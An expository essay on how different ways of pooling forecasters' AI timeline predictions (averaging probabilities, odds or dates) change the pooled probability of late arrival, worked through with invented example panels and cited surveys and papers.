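# How forecast-pooling methods change the late tail of AI timeline distributions

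## What a pooled timeline forecast is and what counts as its tail

An AI timeline forecast estimates how likely it is that artificial intelligence will have reached some milestone by each of a range of future years. Some forecasters use the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others use a system that can handle most office jobs. Even for the same milestone, their dates differ by decades. People who use a group's forecasts usually want a single curve, so an analyst combines them, a step statisticians call pooling. The analyst can average the probabilities, the odds or the dates, or take the median forecast. The probability of arrival after 2050 can be several times higher under one method than under another, even when the individual forecasts are the same.

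### From a few answers to a curve

Most forecasters answer three or four short questions rather than draw a whole probability curve. In the survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within fixed spans, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats give the analyst three pairs of a year and a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the fixed-year questions produced later forecasts than the fixed-probability questions.

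The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, splits the question differently. It first asked panelists for the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists (roughly, a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work, at a tolerable cost). It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement by then, the medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

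For a forecaster who gave exactly those answers, multiplying through by 80% gives a probability of arrival of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% before 2100. These are points on the forecaster's *arrival curve*, which gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. The *late-arrival probability* is one minus the arrival curve. For this forecaster it is 60% at 2050, which includes the 20% for arrival in 2100 or later, or never. A *quantile* is the year at which the arrival curve reaches a given probability. This forecaster's 40% quantile is 2050, and the 50% quantile, or median, falls between 2050 and 2065. A reader who saw only the headline year of 2050 would probably have guessed a late-arrival probability of 50% at 2050.

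An analyst still has to fill in the curve between and beyond the stated points. Earlier analyses of the researcher survey used the gamma distribution, a family of curves whose two adjustable numbers are enough to fit two points exactly but generally not three. Adamczewski shows a respondent who gave a 90% probability of arrival within 150 years, where the fitted gamma curve gave 99.98%. The fit therefore cut the probability of later arrival from 10% to 0.02%. Such errors mostly disappeared when he pooled the whole survey, and he rates the curve family's effect on the combined result as minimal and the pooling rule's effect as high.

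*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the institute's panel, explains that its analysts fit gamma or beta curves to the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, and warns that everything outside that range is extrapolation and may be less reliable. The extrapolation depends on which curve is chosen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years and 75% within 40. An exponential curve fits both answers exactly, and so does a log-logistic curve, in which the odds of arrival grow as a power of time. The forecaster's answers don't favor either curve, but the probability that arrival takes more than 200 years is 0.1% on the exponential curve and 2.5% on the log-logistic one.

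### Hazard, odds and calibration

The *yearly hazard* is the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. Suppose the late-arrival probability is 30% at the end of 2050 and 27% at the end of 2051. The plain probability of arrival during 2051 is 3%, but the hazard is 3 out of 30, or 10%. The late-arrival probability shrinks by the same proportion every year if the hazard is steady, and by a smaller proportion each year if the hazard is falling.

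*Odds* are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1 and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Near 0% or 100%, a small difference in probability can be a large ratio in odds. Probabilities of 1% and 0.1% are less than one percentage point apart, but their odds (1 to 99 and 1 to 999) differ about tenfold. The geometric mean of two forecasters' odds (the square root of their product) therefore falls sharply when one of them moves from 1% to 0.1%, while the plain average of their probabilities hardly changes.

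*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in five of the events they call 20% likely will occur. Checking calibration requires a record of many forecasts, and an AI milestone arrives at most once, so evidence about the calibration of timeline forecasts, or of a method for pooling them, has to come mostly from other questions.

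### Why combine forecasts at all

Analysts pool forecasts because forecasters have different information and make different mistakes. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. They conclude from half a century of later work that combining forecasts usually beats picking the single best one. If half the respondents to a timeline survey answer in years and half in probabilities, the analyst also can't average the raw answers and has to turn each one into a curve before combining them.

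Going one step further and reducing the group to a single year loses most of what matters for late arrival. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the point in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* with the curve of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028 and his median 2030, but the 90% quantile lay beyond 2050. So even he left more than a 10% chance of arrival after 2050. (His dates have been moving. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought his median for a different milestone, automated coding, forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report a slight further shift in the same direction.)

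### Three meanings of "fat tail"

People who call a timeline distribution fat-tailed may mean that it puts a lot of probability after some year, usually 2050. They may instead mean that the late-arrival probability falls slowly through later decades and centuries, which are the *far tail* in the strict sense. Or they may only mean that the distribution is wide, with many years between its early and late quantiles.

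A forecast can easily have one of these properties without another. A forecaster who is certain that the milestone arrives in 2055 has a late-arrival probability of 100% at 2050, but no spread and no probability beyond 2055. Someone who is 90% sure of arrival by 2035 and gives the other 10% to "never" has a late-arrival probability of only 10% at 2050, but it is still 10% in 2500. A forecaster who spreads arrival evenly over the century from 2030 to 2130 has a wide curve, but a late-arrival probability of zero from 2130 on.

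A change of pooling rule can push these properties in opposite directions. The simplest way to see it is with two curves.

### Vertical and horizontal pooling

Suppose forecaster A spreads the probability of arrival evenly from the end of 2030 to the end of 2050, and forecaster B spreads it evenly from the end of 2040 to the end of 2100. Plotted by year, their arrival curves rise in straight lines over those periods.

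*Vertical pooling* fixes a year and combines the probabilities there. At the end of 2050, A's arrival curve is at 100% and B's is at 16.7%, so the average is 58.3% and the pooled late-arrival probability is 41.7%. *Horizontal pooling* fixes a probability and combines the years. A's curve reaches 50% in 2040 and B's in 2070, so the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2055. Averaging the years at every probability gives another straight line, from 2035 to 2075.

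| | A | B | Vertical average | Horizontal average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-arrival probability, end of 2050 | 0% | 83.3% | 41.7% | 62.5% |
| Late-arrival probability, end of 2080 | 0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 10% and 90% quantiles | 2032, 2048 | 2046, 2094 | 2034, 2088 | 2039, 2071 |

Switching from vertical to horizontal averaging raises the probability of arrival after 2050 by half. It also cuts the probability of arrival after 2075 to zero, although B thinks arrival that late is quite likely, and narrows the gap between the 10% and 90% quantiles from 54 years to 32. Whether the tail is fatter depends on which of the three properties is meant. Pooled curves also cross in real forecasts under other rules. In the researcher survey, Adamczewski found that the median curve ran later than the averaged one at first and earlier further out.

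Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, illustrate vertical and horizontal averaging with two bell curves of equal width and different centers. Averaging vertically leaves two humps, one for each forecaster. Averaging horizontally gives a single bell curve of the original width, halfway between them, in a region that both forecasters thought fairly unlikely. They also note that horizontal pooling needs cumulative curves that keep rising, because a flat stretch doesn't give a single year to read off. This is awkward for AI timelines because if a forecaster gives 20% to "never", the arrival curve levels off at 80%, and there is no year to average at the 90% level.

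### Own uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled curve can be wide for two quite different reasons. Each forecaster may be unsure, or the forecasters may be individually confident and contradict one another. With vertical averaging and equal weights, the two add up exactly. Wang and colleagues give the formula in terms of the variance, the average squared distance of a date from the mean date:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar{\mu})^2$$

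Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of forecaster $i$'s curve, $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means, and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The first term is the forecasters' average individual uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between them. A and B have variances of 33 and 300, which average 167. Their mean dates, 2040 and 2070, are each 15 years from the midpoint, so disagreement adds $15^2 = 225$. This is 57% of the total variance of 392.

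The horizontal average of the same two curves has a variance of only 133. B's later dates move the center of the pooled curve, but the gap between the two forecasters does not widen it. The pooled variance is lower than the average of the forecasters' own variances, because averaging the years also averages a narrow curve with a wide one.

Variance can't be used when a forecaster gives some probability to "never", because then there is no mean date. But *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves a version of the split for a broad family of uncertainty measures, including one that applies to a yes-or-no probability, such as the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of 2050.

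Pooling rules differ mainly in how much of the disagreement between forecasters they keep, so the choice of rule matters most where disagreement is large. There is some reason to expect large disagreement at long horizons. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the variance in pooled economic forecasts comes from differences between forecasters. Among its AI experts, that share was about 16% for labor force participation in 2030 and 62% for 2050. For economic growth, it rose from about 15% to a little under a third. These forecasts are of economic quantities rather than arrival dates, and labor force participation showed the largest increase of the five outcomes, but the share rose on all five for this group.

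### A panel of three forecasters

Three invented forecasters, here called fast, middle and slow, make it possible to compare every pooling rule on the same inputs. Each has a constant yearly hazard, counted from the end of 2026: 0.10 for the fast forecaster, 0.05 for the middle one and 0.01 for the slow one. If the hazard $h$ acts continuously, the late-arrival probability after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

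The end of 2050 is 24 years after the start, so for the fast forecaster the exponent is 0.10 × 24 = 2.4, and $e^{-2.4}$ is 9.1%. (Because the hazard acts continuously, a rate of 0.10 works out at a 9.5% chance of arrival over a full year, not quite 10%.)

| Forecaster | Yearly hazard | Median arrival | Late-arrival probability, end of 2050 | Late-arrival probability, end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
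| Fast | 0.10 | 2033 | 9.1% | 0.06% |
| Middle | 0.05 | 2040 | 30.1% | 2.5% |
| Slow | 0.01 | 2096 | 78.7% | 47.7% |

The slow forecaster's probability of arrival after 2050 is almost nine times the fast forecaster's. For arrival after 2100, it is about 780 times as large. The pooled probability of arrival after 2100 therefore depends almost entirely on how the pooling rule treats the slow forecaster, and on whether it treats the fast forecaster's 0.06% as strong evidence against such a late arrival or merely as a number close to zero.

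Constant hazards are a simplification that makes every pool of these three curves easy to work out with a pocket calculator. Real forecasts tend to peak a little way into the future and then decline slowly, whereas a constant hazard always makes the next moment the most likely arrival time. The three curves also give no probability to "never", since each late-arrival probability falls toward zero over time.

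## Averaging the probabilities: the linear pool

The *linear pool* is vertical averaging, with the option of giving some forecasters more weight than others. If $S_i(t)$ is forecaster $i$'s late-arrival probability after $t$ years, and $w_i$ is that forecaster's weight, the pooled late-arrival probability is

$$S_{\text{pool}}(t) = \sum_i w_i\, S_i(t)$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so $n$ equally weighted forecasters each get a weight of $1/n$. For the three-forecaster panel, the pooled probability at the end of 2050 is the average of 9.1%, 30.1% and 78.7%, which is 39.3%. At the end of 2100 it is 16.7%. The pooled median falls in 2043, three years after the middle forecaster's.

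Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, "or even Laplace". They also present a theorem from the early 1980s. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that makes the pooled probability of any event depend only on the probabilities forecasters gave that event, and that matches the forecasters whenever they all agree. For timelines, this means that an analyst gets the same pooled probability of arrival after 2050 from averaging whole curves, averaging decade by decade, or asking forecasters only about arrival after 2050.

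Dietrich and List doubt that the first requirement makes sense for events that bundle unrelated possibilities, such as "snow or wind". Arrival after 2050 is arguably such an event, since it covers arrival in 2051, arrival in 2300 and no arrival at all. Two forecasters can both give it 40% for very different reasons, and the linear pool treats their answers as identical.

Equal weights are the usual choice, because nobody has a track record at predicting a milestone that hasn't happened. Krüger shows that, for a broad family of accuracy measures, equal weights are the best fixed weights if the forecasters are equally accurate on average and every pair is expected to disagree by the same amount. In the three-forecaster panel, the slow forecaster is much further from the other two than they are from each other, so the second condition doesn't seem to hold and equal weights are just a convention.

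### One forecaster is right, but which?

Sampling from the linear pool means picking a forecaster at random, using the weights as probabilities, and then drawing an arrival date from that forecaster's curve. The chance that this date falls after 2050 is the pooled late-arrival probability. The pool therefore describes the beliefs of someone who thinks that one of the curves is correct but doesn't know which. Statisticians call such a distribution a mixture.

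The earlier formula for the pooled variance also follows from the two-step draw. The average squared date on forecaster $i$'s curve is $\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2$, and the pool's average squared date is the weighted average of these values. Subtracting the square of the overall mean date gives the pooled variance, which equals the weighted average of the individual variances plus the weighted variance of the mean dates.

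A constant hazard $h$ has a mean wait of $1/h$ years and a variance of $1/h^2$. The panel's mean waits are therefore 10, 20 and 100 years, and the variances are 100, 400 and 10,000. The individual variances average 3,500, and disagreement between the means adds 1,622, for a pooled variance of 5,122 (a standard deviation of about 72 years). Disagreement accounts for a little under a third of this variance, and nearly all of the rest is the slow forecaster's own uncertainty.

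The weak point of this picture is its assumption that one of the curves is correct. Wang and colleagues report the criticism that the candidates almost never include a true model, and that combining forecasts is often more like gathering scattered information. If each forecaster knows something the others don't, the right response is to combine what they know, which picking one forecaster at random doesn't do.

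### Calibrated forecasters, underconfident pool

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that averaging calibrated forecasts produces a forecast that is too spread out. They measure spread by where each outcome falls on the forecaster's cumulative curve. If an event happens in the year by which the forecaster gave it a 30% chance, its position is 0.3. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12. If the positions bunch toward the middle, their variance is below 1/12 and the curves are too wide, or "overdispersed" in Gneiting and Ranjan's term.

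Because the pool averages the curves, the outcome's position on the pooled curve is the weighted average of its positions on the individual curves. An average of several quantities has a lower variance than the most variable of them unless they are all perfectly correlated, which here would mean that the forecasters always gave the same curve. So if calibrated forecasters ever differ, the outcome's position on the pooled curve has a variance below 1/12.

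Gneiting and Ranjan assume that the weights are fixed and positive and that every pair of forecasters disagrees at least some of the time. They also assume that each forecaster's positions have a variance of 1/12 and range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is a weaker condition than full calibration. They don't assume that the forecasters are independent or that the curves have any particular shape.

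The effect on the tail can be large. Suppose an arrival date is the sum of two independent quantities, and each of two forecasters knows one quantity exactly and has the right distribution for the other. Both forecasters are calibrated. The outcome's percentile in each forecaster's distribution depends only on the quantity that forecaster doesn't know, so the two percentiles are independent. The outcome falls in the last 10% of the pooled distribution only when the two percentiles average more than 90, which happens 2% of the time. The pool therefore overstates the probability of an arrival that late by a factor of five.

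The theorem and the picture of one correct forecaster describe different situations. If one forecaster's curve is correct and chance decides whose, the pool is calibrated but the individual forecasters are not, because when there are several, each is wrong most of the time. The theorem applies when all the forecasters are calibrated but have different information. Which case is closer to AI timelines depends on why the forecasters disagree. Some disagreement comes from incompatible views of how AI progress works, and the mixture is a reasonable model of that. The theorem fits better when forecasters disagree because they know different facts.

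Forecasters may also simply be overconfident, in which case extra spread is useful. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has done well in practice, since the forecasts people feed into it are often too narrow. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work which found that the pool's calibration depends on how many forecasters there are, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree about the location of the outcome. Overconfident forecasters who mostly agree can still produce an overconfident pool. If everyone in a timeline survey shares the same blind spot, averaging their curves won't widen the result enough. (If the pool is too wide instead, an analyst can try to correct it by extremizing.)

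Krüger quantifies the trade-off using accuracy measures on which the linear pool always scores better than its members do on average, by an amount equal to their disagreement. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The three panelists' probabilities of arrival after 2050 have a variance of 0.085, so the pool's Brier score will be 0.085 lower than their average score, whether or not the milestone arrives by 2050.

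Disagreement makes the pool more accurate than its average member and also widens it by the same amount, measured on the same scale. If the members' stated uncertainty matches their actual accuracy on average, the two effects add up, and the pool is underconfident by twice the expected disagreement.

### The latest forecaster and the far tail

With equal weights, the pooled late-arrival probability can't fall below $1/n$ of the latest forecaster's, because the other forecasters can't contribute less than zero. It also can't rise above the latest forecaster's own figure, because it is an average. If $S_{\max}(t)$ is the highest late-arrival probability in the group after $t$ years, then

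$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,S_{\max}(t) \;\le\; S_{\text{pool}}(t) \;\le\; S_{\max}(t)$$

The two limits differ only by the fixed factor $n$, so the pooled far tail declines at the same long-run rate as the latest forecaster's. Adding fast forecasters lowers the tail but doesn't change that rate.

| End of year | Slow forecaster | One third of slow forecaster | Linear pool | Slow forecaster's share of the pool |
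|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 78.7% | 26.2% | 39.3% | 67% |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 15.9% | 16.7% | 95% |
| 2226 | 13.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | over 99.9% |

By 2100 the panel's pool is already close to its lower limit. By the end of 2226, 200 years after the start, the other two forecasters contribute almost nothing, so the pooled probability is about 4.5%, a third of the slow forecaster's.

Equal weights also limit how much one person can change the result. Even a switch from 0% to 100% moves the pool by only $1/n$. If the slow forecaster's probability of arrival after 2050 rises from 99% to 99.99%, their odds go up about a hundredfold, but the panel's pooled probability rises by only a third of a percentage point. In a survey of a thousand people, the same change would add about a thousandth of a point. If the fast forecaster cuts their probability from 9.1% to 0.01%, the pool falls only from 39.3%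 to 36.3%, so one forecaster alone can't rule out late arrival for the group, however good their reasons.

A limit in percentage points still allows a large proportional change when the pooled probability is small. Without the slow forecaster, the panel's probability of arrival after 2100 would be 1.3% instead of 16.7%. If 99 people share the fast forecaster's curve and one has the slow forecaster's, the pooled probability of arrival after 2100 is 0.54%. That is almost nine times what the 99 believe, and the one dissenter supplies 89% of it. This is a good reason to check the few curves that put arrival latest before relying on a survey's far tail, since they may depend more on the analyst's extrapolation than on the respondents' answers.

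### How waiting changes the weights

If the end of 2050 passes without arrival, the fast forecaster looks less credible than before, because that forecaster gave only a 9.1% chance of such a long wait. The slow forecaster gave it 78.7%. Bayes' theorem says to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, and then to rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

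$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i\,S_i(t)}{\sum_j w_j\,S_j(t)}$$

The weights start at a third each and become 7.7% for the fast forecaster, 25.6% for the middle one and 66.7% for the slow one. These are also the forecasters' shares of the pooled probability of late arrival, which is why the slow forecaster's share in the table keeps rising.

The pooled yearly hazard is the average of the individual hazards under these changing weights. At the end of 2026 it is the plain average of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, which is 0.053. It falls to about 0.027 by the end of 2050 and 0.012 by the end of 2100. Although each panelist believes that the hazard is constant, the pooled hazard falls because each year without arrival is evidence for the panelists with lower hazards.

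Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, works out the same mathematics for interest rates. Economists discount a future payment exponentially, just as a constant hazard shrinks the late-arrival probability. If the right interest rate is uncertain, Weitzman argues, they should average the discount factors rather than the rates. He then proves that the effective rate falls over time toward the lowest rate considered possible. In terms of constant hazards, his equation for the speed of the fall is

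$$\frac{d h_{\text{pool}}}{dt} = -\sum_i w_i(t)\,\bigl(h_i - h_{\text{pool}}(t)\bigr)^2$$

The pooled hazard falls each year by roughly the variance of the individual hazards under the current weights. For the panel, the drop is about 0.0014 a year at the start and 0.0007 a year by the end of 2050. The decline slows as the slow forecaster takes up most of the weight in the average.

Forecasters often expect the hazard to rise for a while as AI systems improve, but the pooled hazard can still fall. Suppose one forecaster's hazard starts at 0.20 and another's at 0.01, and both rise by 0.001 a year. After 20 years, the hazards are 0.22 and 0.03, but the pooled hazard has dropped from 0.105 to about 0.034 because almost all the weight has moved to the forecaster with the lower hazard.

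Reliability engineers know this effect from mixed batches of parts. *Asymptotic behavior of mixture failure rates* (Finkelstein and Esaulova, 2005) describes an experiment on a mixed sample of miniature light bulbs. The failure rate first rose, then declined toward zero as the weaker bulbs burned out and left the stronger ones. The paper also shows that a mixed population's failure rate need not approach that of its strongest group when the mixture contains a continuous range of groups with no lower limit on their hazards. The $1/n$ limit rules out such a difference in long-run decline for a finite panel with equal weights.

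An analyst who goes back to equal weights in 2051 gets a different answer. Given no arrival by the end of 2050, the panelists' probabilities of waiting at least another 50 years are 0.7%, 8.2% and 60.7%, which average 23.2%. The original pool implies 16.7% divided by 39.3%, or 42.6%. Multiplying the 39.3% chance of no arrival by 2050 by the new 23.2% gives a 9.1% chance of arrival after 2100, compared with 16.7% in the original pool, even though no panelist has changed their mind. Updating the forecasts and then pooling them with fixed weights gives a different result from pooling first and updating afterwards, so the linear pool lacks what statisticians call external Bayesianity.

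If a new survey were run in 2051, there would be no reason to carry over the old weights. The respondents might be different people, and they would have 24 more years of evidence about AI, most of it more informative than the fact that the milestone hadn't arrived. There would also be no reason to expect the new pooled curve to continue the old one, and a shift between the two wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone had changed their view of AI progress.

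### "Never" answers

Unlike horizontal averaging, the linear pool has no trouble with a forecaster who gives some probability to "never". If forecaster $i$ gives it a probability $q_i$, the pooled late-arrival probability can't fall below

$$\sum_i w_i\,q_i$$

in any year, however distant. The average of the "never" answers becomes a permanent floor under the tail.

Suppose the slow panelist gives 30% to "never" and applies the old curve to the other 70%. The pooled late-arrival probability then has a floor of 10%, a third of 30%. This change raises the pooled probability only from 39.3% to 41.4% at the end of 2050, but from 4.5% to 13.2% at the end of 2226. About three quarters of that 13.2% is the probability of "never". The pooled hazard keeps falling toward zero, as in the case Weitzman allows for where the lowest possible interest rate is zero.

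The far tail therefore depends heavily on what people mean by "never". A respondent who leaves 20% for "not by 2100" may think the milestone is impossible, or may just expect it in the 22nd century. If an analyst treats all 20% as "never", it stays in the tail permanently, but if the analyst fits a curve that eventually reaches 100%, it falls to zero after 2100. Both choices give the same pooled curve through 2100, so that part of the curve can't show which one the analyst made.

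The order of the steps also matters when a survey asks whether the milestone will arrive and then, assuming it does, when, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did. Suppose one forecaster is certain the milestone will arrive before 2100 and gives a 90% chance that it arrives by 2050. A second gives a 20% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if it does arrive before then, a 10% chance that it arrives by 2050. The second forecaster's overall probability of arrival by 2050 is 2%, so the linear pool gives 46%, and the late-arrival probability is 54%.

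If the analyst averages the two questions separately, the pooled chance is 60% for arrival before 2100 and 50% for arrival by 2050 given arrival before 2100. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2050, which raises the late-arrival probability to 70%. Averaging separately gives the second forecaster's late dates as much weight as the first forecaster's early ones, even though the second forecaster saw only a one-in-five chance of arrival before 2100.

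## Averaging the odds: the geometric mean and the logarithmic pool

The linear pool hardly moves when one forecaster cuts a probability from 1% to 0.01%. Analysts who think such a large change of opinion should count for more usually combine forecasts with a geometric mean. They can apply it to a timeline in two ways, which give different probabilities of late arrival.

The *odds pool* takes each year of the arrival curves separately. The analyst turns each forecaster's late-arrival probability into odds, $O_i(t) = S_i(t)/(1-S_i(t))$, takes the geometric mean, and turns the result back into a probability:

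$$O_{\text{pool}}(t) = \Bigl(\prod_i O_i(t)\Bigr)^{1/n}, \qquad S_{\text{pool}}(t) = \frac{O_{\text{pool}}(t)}{1 + O_{\text{pool}}(t)}$$

For the three-forecaster panel, the odds of arrival after 2050 are 0.100, 0.431 and 3.687. Their product is 0.159, and its cube root is 0.541, which is a probability of 35.1%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same calculation, so some authors call it averaging log odds.)

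Geometric means of the probabilities themselves must be rescaled to sum to 100%. The panel's three probabilities of arrival after 2050 have a geometric mean of 27.8%, and its three probabilities of arrival by 2050 have a geometric mean of 51.4%, for a total of only 79.2%. Dividing each mean by that total again gives 35.1% for late arrival.

In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew define geometric pooling in this second way. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into separate cells, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities in each cell, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The odds pool is the case with two cells, "by 2050" and "after 2050".

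The *density log pool* takes the division as far as it will go. It uses each forecaster's probability density $f_i(t)$, which is the probability of arrival per year at each moment, and rescales the geometric mean of the densities over all years at once:

$$f_{\text{pool}}(t) = \frac{\prod_i f_i(t)^{1/n}}{\int_0^\infty \prod_i f_i(u)^{1/n}\,du}$$

Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2015) prove in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* that the integral in the denominator is always finite, so the rescaling works as long as the densities overlap somewhere. On the panel, this pool gives a 27.8% probability of arrival after 2050.

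### Why the division of time matters

Elkin and Pettigrew use two weather forecasters to show how the way outcomes are divided affects the pooled forecast. Both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. The pooled chance of no rain is 50% if an analyst pools over "rain" and "no rain", but 52% if the analyst pools over heavy rain, light rain and no rain, even though both forecasters put it at 50%.

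The same thing happens when an analyst cuts a timeline into more periods.

| Periods | Panel's pooled probability of arrival after 2050 |
|---|---|
| By 2050; after 2050 | 35.1% |
| By 2040; 2041–2050; after 2050 | 35.6% |
| By 2050; 2051–2100; after 2100 | 29.7% |
| Infinitely many (density log pool) | 27.8% |

Before rescaling, splitting a period can lower its total but never raise it, because the geometric mean of two sums is at least as large as the sum of the two geometric means. The total stays the same if the forecasters agree about how probability is spread within the period. The panelists roughly agree about the years before 2050, so splitting those years as finely as possible removes only 3% of their weight. They disagree sharply about the years after 2050. If the milestone hasn't arrived by then, the fast forecaster expects a further wait of 10 years on average, and the slow one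 expects 100. Splitting these later years removes 31% of their weight. The density log pool therefore gives late arrival a lower probability than the odds pool does, partly because the panelists disagree about when a late arrival would happen, even though that disagreement has no obvious bearing on whether arrival will be late.

Pooling odds can also give inconsistent probabilities. Alex Mennen's *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives 32.5% three times, which adds up to 97.5%. For the panel, the odds pool's curve implies a 21.2% chance of arrival between the end of 2040 and the end of 2050, but asking the panelists about that decade directly and pooling their odds gives 13.7%. The analyst can avoid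 such contradictions by calculating every probability from the pooled arrival curve, but this means choosing to give "by year X" questions priority over other questions.

The density log pool gives one answer to both questions and doesn't depend on the units of time, as a comment under *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows. If forecasters switch from years to another increasing scale, such as the logarithm of the waiting time, the switch multiplies all their densities at any given point by the same factor. It multiplies the geometric mean by that factor too, so the pooled forecast stays the same.

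### The average hazard

With constant hazards, the density log pool has a simple form. Forecaster $i$'s density is $h_i e^{-h_i t}$, and the geometric mean of $n$ such densities is

$$\Bigl(\prod_i h_i\Bigr)^{1/n} e^{-\bar h t}, \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$$

Rescaling changes only the constant in front, so the pooled curve is another exponential, with a hazard equal to the average of the forecasters' hazards. Carvalho and colleagues similarly find that pooling beta distributions, which are often used for unknown proportions, gives another beta distribution whose two parameters are averages of the forecasters' parameters.

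The panel's average hazard is 0.053 per year, so the density log pool's late-arrival probability halves every 13 years. In the long run, the linear pool's halves every 69 years, the same as the slow forecaster's, so the density log pool's tail falls more than five times as fast.

The odds pool ends up falling at the same rate. For constant hazards, its late-arrival odds are

$$O_{\text{pool}}(t) = \frac{e^{-\bar h t}}{\prod_i \bigl(1 - e^{-h_i t}\bigr)^{1/n}}$$

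The numerator is the density log pool's late-arrival probability. The denominator is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the milestone has already arrived, which approaches 1 over time. Small odds are almost equal to the corresponding probability, so the two pools converge.

| End of year | Slow forecaster | Linear pool | Odds pool | Density log pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 78.7% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
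| 2100 | 47.7% | 16.7% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2226 | 13.5% | 4.5% | 0.0024% | 0.0023% |

The medians give no warning of this. The linear pool and the odds pool both reach 50% in 2043, about half a year apart, and differ by only four percentage points at 2050. For arrival after 2100, the linear pool's probability is seven times the odds pool's. (The density log pool reaches 50% at the end of 2039.)

All three panelists think the hazard is constant, but the pools differ in how it changes over time. In the linear pool it falls, because each year without the event shifts weight toward the forecaster with the lowest hazard. In the density log pool it stays at 0.053, as if a single forecaster were sure of a compromise value. In the odds pool it starts at 0.037, the geometric mean of the three hazards, rises to 0.049 by the end of 2050, and later slightly exceeds 0.053 before settling there.

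A single forecaster with late dates affects the late tail much less under these rules than under the linear pool. In the earlier group of 99 fast forecasters and one slow one, the linear pool gave a 0.54% probability of arrival after 2100. The density log pool gives 0.065%, barely above the 0.061% that the 99 fast forecasters assign.

A dissenter with early dates matters much more. Suppose a fourth person joins the original panel with a yearly hazard of 0.5, which means a median arrival in the first half of 2028. The probability of arrival after 2050 drops from 39.3% to 29.5% in the linear pool, from 35.1% to 3.0% in the odds pool, and from 27.8% to 1.9% in the density log pool. The newcomer may never have thought about 2050. If the analyst fitted an exponential curve to a median of 2028, the newcomer's late-arrival probability of 0.0006% came from that curve, and both geometric pools use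 it unadjusted.

Geometric pooling doesn't always produce a fast-falling tail. If every forecaster's late-arrival probability falls as a power of time, as on a log-logistic curve, both pools also fall as a power of time, with the average exponent. But a single exponential curve in the group makes the pooled tail fall exponentially. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a related theorem about densities whose logarithm never curves upward. The density log pool of such densities is always another density of this kind, and no other pooling rule guarantees this. These densities have a single peak and a hazard that never falls, so the linear pool of the panel's three exponential curves isn't one of them, because its hazard falls.

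### Confident forecasts pull in both directions

Averaging odds doesn't always make late arrival look less likely, as five forecasters' probabilities of arrival after 2050 show.

| Probabilities of arrival after 2050 | Linear pool | Odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% | 23.4% | 14.1% |
| 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 99.9% | 27.4% | 33.1% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

In the original group, the odds pool is well below the linear pool. Raising the 80% forecast to 99.9% multiplies that forecaster's odds by about 250 and the pooled odds by the fifth root of 250, about 3. The odds pool's probability more than doubles and overtakes the linear pool's, even though four of the five forecasters still put late arrival at 20% or less. Lowering the 2% forecast to 0.01% divides the pooled odds by almost the same factor but barely changes the linear pool.

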